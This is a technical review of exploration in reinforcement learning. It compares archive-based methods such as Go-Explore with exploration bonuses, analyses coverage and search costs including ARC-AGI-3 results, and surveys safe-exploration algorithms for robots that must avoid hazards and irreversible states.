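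Each method had advantages. Agent57 was tested without sticky actions, which made its games easier, and it trained on 100 billion frames. Go-Explore used 30 billion, or 40 billion in Solaris, but it could reload states during training. The table therefore can't establish which method is better overall. It does show that an archive isn't necessary for above-human scores in these games, and that neither method scored higher in all of them.

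Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL), which another team published in 2019 after the first Go-Explore paper, is more similar to Go-Explore. It also keeps an archive, returns to stored states with a trained policy and then explores. After 3.2 billion frames, Go-Explore with a trained return policy scored about 18,000 points more than DTSIL in Montezuma's Revenge and about 6,000 more in Pitfall, even though only Go-Explore was tested with sticky actions.

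DTSIL gives its policy a longer stretch of the stored path, while Go-Explore gives it only the next cell. DTSIL also explores with random actions alone, and later in training it concentrates on its best-scoring paths. In Pitfall, DTSIL's cells also recorded the positive reward collected so far. Because both methods use archives, the comparison does not show whether an archive is better than a bonus. It does suggest that how a method returns and explores matters a great deal once it has an archive.

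### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments provide less evidence about whether archive-based methods still perform best. *TopoExplore*, published in 2026, still uses Go-Explore as its baseline, but both methods use archives. The tests of SIERL did not include plain Go-Explore.

In their study of a small penalty for exploratory actions, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen also tested whether the benefit of exploring depends on the agent's memory. They combined two exploration bonuses with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory, and ran each combination ten times. None of the experiments used an archive.

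In one task, the agent had to discover an invisible path by trial and error, and every wrong step sent it back. One of the bonuses raised the success rate from 17 to 63 per cent for a network called GatedDeltaNet, but only from 14 to 18 per cent for a GRU, an older type of memory network. For the network without memory, the rate fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. In another task, the agent had to find an object near the start and remember it until it reached a junction. Three memory networks, including the GRU, performed no better than chance without a bonus, and the same bonus raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points. In a third task, the agent had to repeat a sequence that it saw on a fixed schedule. The bonuses made almost no difference, since exploring could not reveal anything more.

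These results matter for archives because finding a state is useful only if the final policy can use what the search found. Go-Explore's Atari policies contain a GRU layer, and the 2019 failure to learn the full-length Pitfall paths may have been a memory problem. A different memory network might have helped, but this is conjecture, since Malegaonkar and colleagues tested neither Pitfall nor an archive.

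None of these three papers compares an archive method with the strongest bonus-based methods on the same hard games, so they don't show which approach now performs better. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same access to saved states, the same game knowledge and the same memory network, and would count all the computation needed to produce the final policy.

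## Even coverage when the goal is narrow

An archive leads an agent to visit everything it can reach, but most tasks only require reaching one place by one route. Whether the extra visits are wasted depends on how much the agent already knows about the goal and the route.

### Measuring evenness

Two numbers describe coverage: the share of reachable cells that the agent has visited, and the normalised entropy H of its visits, which measures how evenly they are spread. Go-Explore also uses normalised entropy to compare cell settings. Here H covers all N reachable cells, including any that the agent has never visited. Coverage is uniform when H = 1, meaning that the agent has visited every reachable cell equally often.

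Below that maximum, one agent can have a higher share than another but a lower H. Suppose there are 100 reachable cells. An agent that spends half its time in one cell and divides the rest evenly over the other 99 has reached every cell, but its H is only 0.65. An agent that divides its time evenly over 50 cells and never enters the others has an H of 0.85. The share matters more for finding a hidden goal, because the second agent may never find it. Evenness also matters when training a policy, which learns little from one visit to a cell.

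Go-Explore's count-based weight, 1/√(C_seen + 1), evens out visits across cells, but slowly. If one cell has been seen 99 times and a second never, and each attempt adds a visit only to the chosen cell, the first will have about 158 visits by the time the second has 99. When the second reaches 1,000, the first will have about 1,020.

Real visits are less even than this because an agent that walks to its target also visits everything on the way. In a corridor of ten cells, each chosen equally often, the agent passes the nearest cell on every trip and the farthest on one trip in ten. H is still 0.93, so the loss is small here. A more serious problem is that N is unknown, so the program can balance visits only among the cells it has found. Its counts may look even while whole areas are missing. Go-Explore left areas unexplored like this when Gallouédec and Dellandréa gave it large cells in their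 maze.

### When the goal could be anywhere

The main argument for even coverage is that it minimizes the average search time in the worst case. Suppose the goal is in one of N cells, and each time the agent looks, it checks cell i with probability qᵢ. It then needs 1/qᵢ looks on average to find a goal in that cell. An adversary who knows these probabilities will hide the goal in the cell with the smallest one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the smallest can't exceed 1/N, and it reaches 1/N only when they are all equal. Even coverage therefore takes N looks on average wherever the goal is, and uneven coverage takes more in the worst case. An agent that remembers which cells it has checked can reduce the average to (N + 1)/2 looks by going through them in random order, but it still has to treat them all alike.

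Designers usually know something about where the goal is. If it is in cell i with probability gᵢ, the average number of looks is Σ gᵢ/qᵢ, and this is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of gᵢ. For example, suppose that ten of 100 cells have a 9 per cent chance each of containing the goal, and the other 90 share the remaining 10 per cent:

| How the agent divides its looks | Average looks | If the goal is in a likely cell | If it is in an unlikely cell |
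|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to the probabilities | 100 | 11 | 900 |
| In proportion to their square roots | 36 | 20 | 180 |

Looking in proportion to the probabilities is no better on average than looking evenly, because the goal is occasionally in an unlikely cell and takes very long to find there. The square-root rule cuts the average by almost two thirds but raises the worst case from 100 looks to 180. So even rough knowledge of the goal is a reason to cover the environment unevenly, while still searching the unlikely cells.

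An agent can't choose its visit probabilities directly, because it has to reach each cell through others. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to get as close to an even spread as the environment allows. The algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates how often the current mixture visits each state and assigns high rewards to the rarely visited ones. It then finds a policy that does well under those rewards and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

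The even spread is only one possible target. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) describes state marginal matching, a 2019 method by Lee and colleagues that tries to match the agent's visits to any distribution the user specifies. With a uniform target, this amounts to maximum-entropy exploration. A user who knows roughly where the goal is could instead set the target with the square-root rule.

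### Being ready for any reward

Finding one hidden goal is easier than preparing for every possible reward, which is the problem Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied in their 2020 paper *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In their setup, the agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to produce a policy within ε of the best one without exploring further.

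The table shows how the number of exploratory episodes grows with the number of states S and actions A. It leaves out constants, the effect of episode length and some logarithmic factors. The middle row comes from a 2020 paper by Zhang, Ma and Singla, *Task-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

| What the agent prepares for | Growth in episodes | Extra factor with 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
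| One known reward | S·A/ε² | None |
| N rewards, fixed before exploration | log N · S·A/ε² | About 2 for 10 rewards, 7 for 1,000 |
| Any reward at all | S²·A/ε² | 1,000 |

The last row has an extra factor of S because the agent has to learn more about each action. With one known reward, it needs only the average value of the states the action leads to, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on how many of those states there are. If the reward could be anything, the agent needs the probability of every possible next state, because a later reward may depend on any of them. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the S² in general.

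Preparing for a few goals therefore takes far fewer trials than preparing for every possible reward. Even 1,000 goals, one for each state, would add a factor of only about 7. The factor of 1,000 comes from preparing for rewards that combine many states in arbitrary ways, which few applications need. That factor also depends on the environment being random. In a deterministic environment, one trial of an action in a given state shows exactly where it leads, so S·A trials are enough to prepare for any reward.

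The top row still contains S, even though the agent knows the reward. In the worst case, any untried action in any state could start the best route, so the agent has to try nearly all of them. A narrow goal reduces exploration only if the agent also knows something about how to reach it.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also want an agent that is ready for any reward, but they do not aim for even visits. They cite the objection that exploration bonuses which ignore rewards may send the agent to parts of the environment unrelated to the task. Their agent learns to predict how often a policy will visit each state and action, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these predicted visits by any reward function and adding up the results gives the policy's value, so the agent can respond to a new reward without further training.

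To decide where to explore, the method trains several versions of the predictor and runs a policy whose predicted value differs between them. The agent then goes where its predictions of value are uncertain, even if it has been there often, and can ignore a rarely visited area whose effect on value it can already predict. In simulated control tasks, the method needed considerably less data than the other exploration methods tested.

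### A goal 20 steps away

On a grid, it is easy to calculate how much extra searching an agent does when it ignores a known direction. If the goal is 20 steps due east on open ground, an agent can walk straight there in 20 steps. A search that expands evenly in all directions has to cover the nearer cells first. The number of cells within n steps of the start is 2n² + 2n + 1 in two dimensions and (2n + 1)(2n² + 2n + 3)/3 in three. For n = 20, that is 841 cells in two dimensions and 11,521 in three, or about 42 and 576 times the length of the direct walk. Doubling the distance doubles the walk but multiplies the number of cells searched by about four in two dimensions and eight in three.

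If a straight wall 31 cells long stands halfway between the start and the goal, centred on the line between them, the shortest route goes round one end and takes 52 steps.

| Search method | Cells searched on open ground | Cells searched with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Only move closer to the goal | 21 | Never arrives |
| Expand evenly | Up to 841 | Up to 4,970 |
| Expand evenly, but favour cells on short routes to the goal | 21 | Up to 918 |

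These counts include the starting cell. The agent that only moves closer to the goal stops at the wall, like the coffee robot in front of its deceptive reward. The even search needs almost six times as many cells as before, but it finds the way around the wall.

The last row uses A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. It expands the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and remaining grid distance to the goal, where the distance ignores walls. On open ground, it searches only the straight line if it breaks ties in favour of cells nearer the goal. When the wall blocks that line, it widens the search only as far as needed to get round. It never discards the other cells, so a misleading direction slows it down but doesn't make it fail.

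An agent can also try the direct walk first and fall back on even coverage if it fails. Counting one step per cell, a failed walk wastes at most 20 steps, while a successful one saves up to 841. Trying the direct walk first is therefore worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 2.4 per cent of the time (20/841). When there is a plausible direct route and a failed attempt wastes only time, there is little reason to start with even coverage.

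Even coverage is a better choice when distance to the goal leads the search in the wrong direction. If the goal is behind a locked door and the key is 20 steps to the west, A* guided by distance to the door would search the cells on the door's side before it reached the key. An even search would reach the key no later than any other place 20 steps away.

### Novelty in open spaces

Novelty search does not aim for the goal, so how well it works depends on whether the space is enclosed. An agent in a closed maze eventually runs out of new dead ends, and the only new places left are on the way to the goal, but in an open space it can keep finding new places that bring it no closer.

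For instance, a closed maze on a 41-by-41 grid contains at most 1,681 cells. If someone removes the outer wall and the surroundings are open, a search that extends 100 steps in every direction has about 20,200 cells to visit, and at most about 8 per cent of them are inside the old maze. A search that gives all new positions equal value would spend most of its effort outside.

Count-weighted archives have a similar weakness. Each additional floor cell makes the program less likely to select the cell beside a door, as in *TopoExplore*'s open field.

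Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search as a remedy in 2010. It rewards a new behaviour only if it also meets a basic requirement set by the designer. In two maze tasks, it found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search aimed at the goal. The requirement shrinks the space of acceptable behaviours but doesn't rank them. However, if the designer chose a requirement that ruled out a necessary intermediate step, it would bring back the problem that novelty search was meant to avoid.

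### Leaning towards the goal

SIERL, which ranks frontier sub-goals by travel cost, applies a similar idea to learning agents. It steers exploration towards the goal while still expanding the frontier. Its ablation experiments, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, show what the agent gains and loses when it covers more of the environment.

One of these components is the filter that excludes states the agent already knows well. Without it, the agent practised reaching a wider range of places and got better at reaching random goals, but it struggled to learn the main goal consistently. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the size of the network may limit how well it can learn one particular goal alongside many others. If so, learning to reach irrelevant places uses capacity that the main task needs, a drawback of broad coverage that cell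 counts don't measure.

SIERL also limits how far the agent strays from the task. If the agent meets a new state on its way to a sub-goal, it may abandon the sub-goal and head for the main goal at once. Removing this rule made the agent slightly worse at reaching the main goal.

An agent can also learn how much to explore. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to play Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice and at least one goal. They gave it no exploration bonus, only a reward that was larger the sooner it reached a goal. The agent played each grid for an average of 30 episodes, so what it learned in one episode could help in the next.

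On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the agent scored 0.67. When it got a new grid after every episode, the score fell to −0.05. It also fell to about zero when the agent could remember only 64 tokens (units of recorded experience) instead of 1,024. In the published example, the agent moved around widely at first, then covered less of the grid as it learned what it needed to know and concentrated on paths to the nearest goal.

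This is weak evidence about hard exploration problems. The training data came from random actions, so the agent never had to find the first rewards with its own strategy. Random play can reach the goal in a grid of 16 squares, but it almost never does so in Montezuma's Revenge.

### ARC-AGI-3: the cost of every action

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the goal is narrow but unknown. That favours broad coverage, but the scoring penalises every action beyond the number people need. Each game has several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and receives no instructions, not even about how to win.

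Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tried systematic coverage on six games from an early version of the benchmark. Their program learns nothing in the sense of training a network. It keeps a graph of the game, which serves as its archive:

1. It divides each frame into patches of a single colour and hides what looks like the status bar. Otherwise the countdown of remaining steps would make every frame look new.
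2. It turns the simplified frame into a short code. Frames with the same code count as the same state.
3. For each state, it records which actions it has tried and where they led.
4. It picks an untried action in the current state at random from the most promising group. In games that use mouse clicks, it sorts the patches into five groups by how much they look like buttons or objects.
5. If no promising action is left in the current state, it follows the shortest known route to a state that has one. Once it has exhausted a group everywhere it can reach, it adds the next.

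This is an archive whose return step repeats known moves, which works because the games are deterministic. The program also aims to try every action in every state, whereas Go-Explore only aims to reach every cell.

With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 levels, ten of them in the three private games. Random play solved six private levels, and an agent that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code solved five. Rudakov and colleagues report that the program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in full eight-hour runs.

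In the official competition, their program solved only 12 private levels because of a bug, but still came third. It didn't record game-resetting actions as tried, so it could repeat the same one indefinitely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* credits the winner with 18 levels and the runner-up with 13. The corrected program's median of 16 levels would have put it second. The winner used a learning method without a graph of this kind, so systematic coverage was competitive but not the best approach.

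Some of the gain also came from the image processing. Random play that clicked on patches instead of single squares solved five levels of the game vc33 and two of ft09, as many as the full method solved with the same number of actions. The graph mattered more in as66, where the full method solved seven levels, while a version that preferred untried actions but did not plan routes back to them solved four.

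### Where the graph grows too large

Systematic coverage broke down as the levels became more complex. These are the median numbers of actions that the program needed per level, over five runs:

| Level | ls20 | ft09 | as66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 125 | 39 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 177 | 44 |
| 3 | Not solved | 20,000 | 123 |
| 4 | Not solved | Not solved | 99 |

Each run allowed at most 96,000 actions per game. In as66, the program solved all nine levels, each in a median of 3,400 actions or fewer. In ls20 and ft09, no run got past the last level for which the table gives a number, although according to the paper's discussion, the program broke down at level 6 in ft09.

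Rudakov and colleagues note that the resources their method needs grow in proportion to the number of states. That number can grow exponentially with the number of objects. A puzzle with 10 independent on-off switches has 1,024 states, and one with 20 has over a million. A player who works out that the switches must match a pattern can set all 20 in at most 20 moves. The graph cannot represent such a pattern, so each combination is a separate state in it.

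The method would also fail if the same action had random results, or if two situations that look identical needed different actions. One level of ls20 already hides part of the board.

### Counting actions

The early competition ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, so a program could spend 20,000 actions on one level without much harm. The full benchmark counts them much more strictly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

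S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number that a fairly efficient human player needed on a first attempt. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, an agent that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps only 25 per cent of the credit, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls a quadratic exploration penalty. At five times the baseline it would keep 4 per cent, and official runs of costly models stop at that point. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), resetting a level also counts as an action and returns the agent only to the start of the current level. To explore from a distant state after a reset, the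 agent must repeat the actions needed to reach it, and those actions count again.

The effect on systematic coverage is severe. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that level 6 of vc33 takes humans about 50 actions. In the early version, the graph program needed a median of 69,000 actions to complete it. If the level has not changed, the program would have been stopped after about 250 actions and received no credit for the level.

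The benchmark's designers use the same kind of graph to check their own games. Their program starts at the beginning of a level, tries the available actions and merges paths that lead to identical states, including the parts players can't see. It then estimates how likely random play is to win. The designers required a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000, except on introductory levels. On the first level of ls20, for example, the chance is 1 in 355. Broad coverage suits this job because the designers want to find every shortcut and the simulated steps take little compute.

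### Understanding instead of coverage

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.50 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models on equal terms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

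With that second harness and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. It says brute-force approaches still do, but leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

This is strong evidence that an agent can find a narrow, unknown goal without broad coverage of the real environment, at least in games with fixed rules and no randomness. Exhaustive search may still be useful, because the score counts only actions in the game. An agent that has worked out the rules can search its own model of the game as thoroughly as it likes without lowering its score.

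Astra did something like this in a separate test where it could run code. For each game, it wrote a model, search algorithms and planners. If the model is missing a rule, the search can find a plan that works in the model but fails in the game. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra therefore also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

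## Exploring where some states do harm

An agent that covers its surroundings evenly also visits the places where it can do damage. A hazard is a state that causes harm when the agent enters it, whether or not the reward reflects that harm. How serious the harm is depends on where the agent is exploring and whether anyone can undo it.

### The price of full coverage

If a robot drives off a cliff in a closed simulator, the program reloads a saved state and loses only a little computing time. When a physical robot makes the same mistake, someone has to repair the damage, which isn't always possible.

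An irreversible state is one from which the agent cannot return to where it was. The state itself may do no damage. For example, a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater can work perfectly and still never explore anywhere else.

Suppose an environment has 10,000 cells, and 1 per cent of them, scattered at random, are hazards. An agent that covers every cell enters all 100 hazards at least once, whereas one that follows a path of 20 cells enters 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 hazards on average and has an 82 per cent chance of entering none.

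| Where the agent explores | Full coverage | One 20-cell path |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulator | At least 100 reloads | 0.2 reloads on average |
| Real environment, repairable damage | At least 100 repairs | 0.2 repairs on average |
| Real environment, fatal hazards | 100 lost robots | An 18% chance of losing one robot |

A single robot cannot cover the whole environment if hazards are fatal. If it visits new cells in random order, it meets its first hazard at about the 99th cell on average, after seeing less than 1 per cent of the environment.

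The comparison favors the short path because it assumes the path is already known. An agent that must search half of the cells to find the goal enters about 50 hazards. But uniform coverage usually requires many visits to each cell, and at ten visits per cell, the agent enters hazards 1,000 times.

### Rare cells beside a hazard

Count-based selection can make this worse by sending the agent to the edges of hazards more often than random selection would. Go-Explore weights each cell by 1/√(C_seen + 1), which favours cells the agent has rarely seen. Cells beside a hazard tend to have low counts because attempts that come near the hazard often end early.

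Suppose an agent explores by moving at random in four directions, and falling into a pit ends the attempt. In a cell with a pit on one side, each move has a one in four chance of ending the attempt. On open floor, the agent uses all its allowed steps and crosses the same cells repeatedly.

After a while, the agent may have seen the edge cell, which is beside the pit, 8 times and each of ten floor cells 99 times. The weights are then 0.33 for the edge cell and 0.1 for each floor cell, so the program starts 25 per cent of its attempts at the edge cell. If it chose evenly among the 11 cells, it would start 9 per cent there. In a quarter of the attempts that start at the edge cell, the agent falls into the pit on its first move.

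A penalty for falling in would affect which path the archive keeps for a cell, but not which cell the program picks, because these weights contain only visit counts. The neighbour bonus for Montezuma's Revenge could make the problem worse. If the program never stores the pit as a cell, the edge cell always has a missing neighbour and keeps its bonus, as cells beside a wall do. TopoExplore could also treat a pool of hazards as an unexplored room and make dozens of attempts around its rim.

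These are deductions from the selection rules. They are not a concern in a closed simulator, where the edge of a hazard is often worth exploring because the way forward may lie on the other side.

### Harm that the final score hides

An agent can learn to avoid hazards perfectly and still do a lot of harm while it learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues, includes a small test of this. A robot that isn't waterproof must cross an island to reach a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step, it receives its distance to the nearest water cell, so it has the information it needs to stay dry from the start.

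They trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both solved the task, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a limit, so neither used it. The agents explored without an archive and both algorithms are now old, but the test is still a clear example of why a finished policy's behaviour is no evidence that its training was safe.

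### A way out and a way back

An archive stores a path from the start to each cell, which is evidence that the agent can reach the cell but not that it can get back. The word "return" obscures this difference because in Go-Explore it means going to a stored state again, whereas in research on safe exploration it means going back to the start.

An agent that cannot reset to a saved state can get stuck where movement is easier in one direction than the other. A rover that slides down a steep slope into a crater would add the crater floor to its archive as a new discovery. In a simulator, the program could then restore any other archived state and continue exploring. On Mars, the archive would still list the other places the rover has been, but the rover could not climb out to reach them.

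Storing routes home as well would not solve the problem, because the agent could record such a route only after travelling it. It would still learn about a trap by falling into it. To explore safely, an agent has to judge whether it can get back from a state before entering it. Archive methods include no way to make this judgement, although other researchers had developed some before Go-Explore existed.

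### Requiring a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from ergodicity, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Most proofs that an exploration method works assume ergodicity, which lets the method send the agent to rarely visited states without accounting for what happens next. Physical systems are rarely ergodic; for example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

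Demanding a guaranteed return would rule out almost everything, since there is nearly always some tiny chance of disaster. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.98. The agent explores until a random recall time T, then switches to a second policy that tries to bring it home. The exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy succeeds with probability at least δ. Safe exploration then becomes a constrained problem:

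maximise E[Σ γᵗ · (reward + exploration bonus)], subject to P(the agent gets home from s_T) ≥ δ.

Here t counts steps and s_T is the state at the moment of recall. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so if γ is 0.999, the agent has about 1,000 steps on average. The probability of getting home accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The formula works with any exploration bonus, including a count-based one.

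Simpler definitions of safety are inadequate. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the agent visits a state and what it does there. Requiring only that a safe route home exists is also too weak, because the agent may not know which route is safe. For example, the safe route might be equally likely to go left or up, and the wrong choice would be fatal.

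Averaging over the possibilities is also misleading. Suppose an agent's attempts to climb a slope are equally likely to all succeed or all fail. A model that averages these two cases gives each attempt a 50 per cent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts appears to be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, however many times the agent tries.

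Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They replace the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check. The new constraint uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. In their grid worlds, the penalty for a move that succeeds with probability p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a move with a 50 per cent chance of success, 0.18 for one with a 90 per cent chance, and zero for a certain one. The algorithm finds the best policy for returning under this penalty, then the best exploring policy that still satisfies the constraint. In practice, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the agent sometimes avoided acceptable moves.

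They tested the method on a height map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, which turned craters into traps. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
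| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned little. Even under the strictest workable requirement, the rover learned more than twice as much. When the requirement was set to 100 per cent, it could not explore at all. A constraint based on the plain average model did as badly as no constraint, which confirms that the objection to averaging matters in practice.

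The results come from one area and measure what the rover learned, not how often it would be lost over many missions. The 98 per cent safety level applies to each plan separately rather than to the whole mission, because the rover replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home. If each of 100 successive plans carried the full 2 per cent risk allowed, and the risks were independent, the rover's chance of getting all the way back would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

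### Judging a cell from its neighbours

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) separated the safety of a state from the agent's ability to get back from it, which reduced the computation. In its method, SafeMDP, the agent knows where each move leads but does not know in advance which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, and the agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold h.

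The agent predicts the values of unvisited states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unmeasured values from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error. The theory also assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. From a state s′ whose value is at least l, the agent can then certify any state s for which

l − L · (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

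Suppose h is 0, L is 1 per metre, and the agent is confident that its current position has a value of at least 3. Everything within 3 metres must then be safe. If further measurements raise that lower limit to 5, the certified area extends to 5 metres.

Being safe is only one condition for entering a cell. SafeMDP repeats these steps:

1. It certifies new states as safe from what it has measured.
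2. It keeps only those that the agent can reach in one step from the area already open to it, and from which a path through certified states leads back.
3. Among the open states, it identifies those where a measurement might enlarge the certified area, and picks the one with the most uncertain value.
4. The agent takes the shortest safe path there and measures.

Like a count-based archive, SafeMDP prioritizes little-known states, but only among those that have already passed the checks. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

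The proof assumes that the agent starts in an area it already knows to be safe and can move around in freely. It also assumes that moves are deterministic and that the safety value is smooth, since otherwise the agent could not use a measurement in one cell to predict the safety of the next.

They tested SafeMDP on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, in squares of one metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at a more cautious 25. On one side was a hill too steep to climb, and on another a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move:

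| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the way-back requirement | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Without the preference for cells that could enlarge the safe area | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of it |
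| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe move after a while |

The second and third rows show what happens when the rover meets only one of the two requirements. A rover that never attempts a dangerous slope can still get stranded, and a rover that checks only for a way back can rely on a map on which every slope looks passable. The second-to-last row shows that caution alone does not make exploration efficient.

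In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration, and they used a narrower margin of error than the theorem's proof requires. The proof therefore does not cover the successful run, though the run is evidence that the method can work on realistic terrain.

### When moves go wrong

Real robots skid, so a route planned to be safe may pass too close to an edge. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to moves with random results. The target cell must still be safe, and so must every cell where the agent might end up on the way. The agent must also be able to get back from all of them, even if it skids again.

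To find the cells with a way back, the program starts with the set of cells it estimates to be safe. It keeps a cell only if some action there has a chance of leading towards home and no chance of leaving the set. Removing one cell can make its neighbours fail this test, so the program repeats the test until no more cells are removed.

The first experiment used a grid in which the agent moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped to one of the two diagonals. In a corridor one cell wide between two pits, each step would end in a pit 65 per cent of the time, but a planner that modelled only the intended move would treat the corridor as safe.

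Shinde and colleagues compared their method with a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that assumes moves go as planned. To make the comparison fairer, they let the 2019 method check the next cell in its plan and replan if that cell looked unsafe.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
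| Continuous space, 425 trials | Earlier method | 42% | 50% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | The same, with a relaxable margin | 88% | 10% |
| Pushing objects, 55 trials | Earlier method | 36% | 51% |
| Pushing objects, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, two settings | 76–82% | 0–4% |

The advantage is large in every test, but a perfect record in 80 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4 per cent. The version tested in continuous space also omits the check for a way back, which is difficult when there are infinitely many positions. It checks only that the agent is safe where it might land, so the agent can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues attribute this version's violations and failed attempts mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

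When the agent finds no acceptable target, the program lowers its safety margin by 1 per cent and tries again, down to a fixed minimum. With this relaxable margin, the agent finishes more often but also breaks the limit more often.

In the object test, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers that looked identical but had different weights and centres of mass, without tipping any of them by more than about 18 degrees. The team also ran the test on a physical arm with partly filled crisp tubes. The arm got through in both arrangements they tried, though two are too few to measure reliability. A version that went straight to the goal knocked tubes over.

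The method requires a safe place to start and the probabilities that the agent's moves will go wrong. It also assumes that the safety value is smooth and that a sensor can measure it. In the grid test, the danger increased gradually towards the centre of each hazard, so the agent had some warning as it approached.

### How far safe exploration can go

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how much of an environment an agent can ever explore without breaking a safety limit. The agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists every state an action might lead to but not how likely each one is. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that the agent can use indefinitely, because every state in the zone respects the limit and every possible next state is also in the zone.

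A more accurate model rules out some bad outcomes, which enlarges the zone, and a larger zone gives the agent more data to improve the model. The algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and improving the model until neither changes, a point the paper calls the equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if the agent can use data collected inside it to update its model of actions outside it. They argue that this requires the environment to be continuous, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose results can differ by at most twice the distance between two state-action pairs. If one pair takes the agent to the 10-metre mark, an untried pair at a distance of 0.5 must take it somewhere between 9 and 11 metres. If there is a drop at 10.5 metres, the agent cannot safely try that action. If the agent learns that another pair, only 0.2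 from the untried one, also leads to the 10-metre mark, the range narrows to between 9.6 and 10.4 metres. The agent can then try the action, provided it can continue safely from anywhere in that range.

At the equilibrium, some safe states may remain outside the zone, and the agent never visits them because it cannot verify them without taking a risk. A safe area on the far side of a strip of hazards may stay unexplored for the same reason, although archive-based exploration in a simulator could find it easily. In the paper's experiments on classic control tasks, the agent reached the equilibrium within a few rounds and without violations. The theory assumes deterministic moves and an initial model that always includes the true outcome. Finding the best possible model exactly is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm approximates it.

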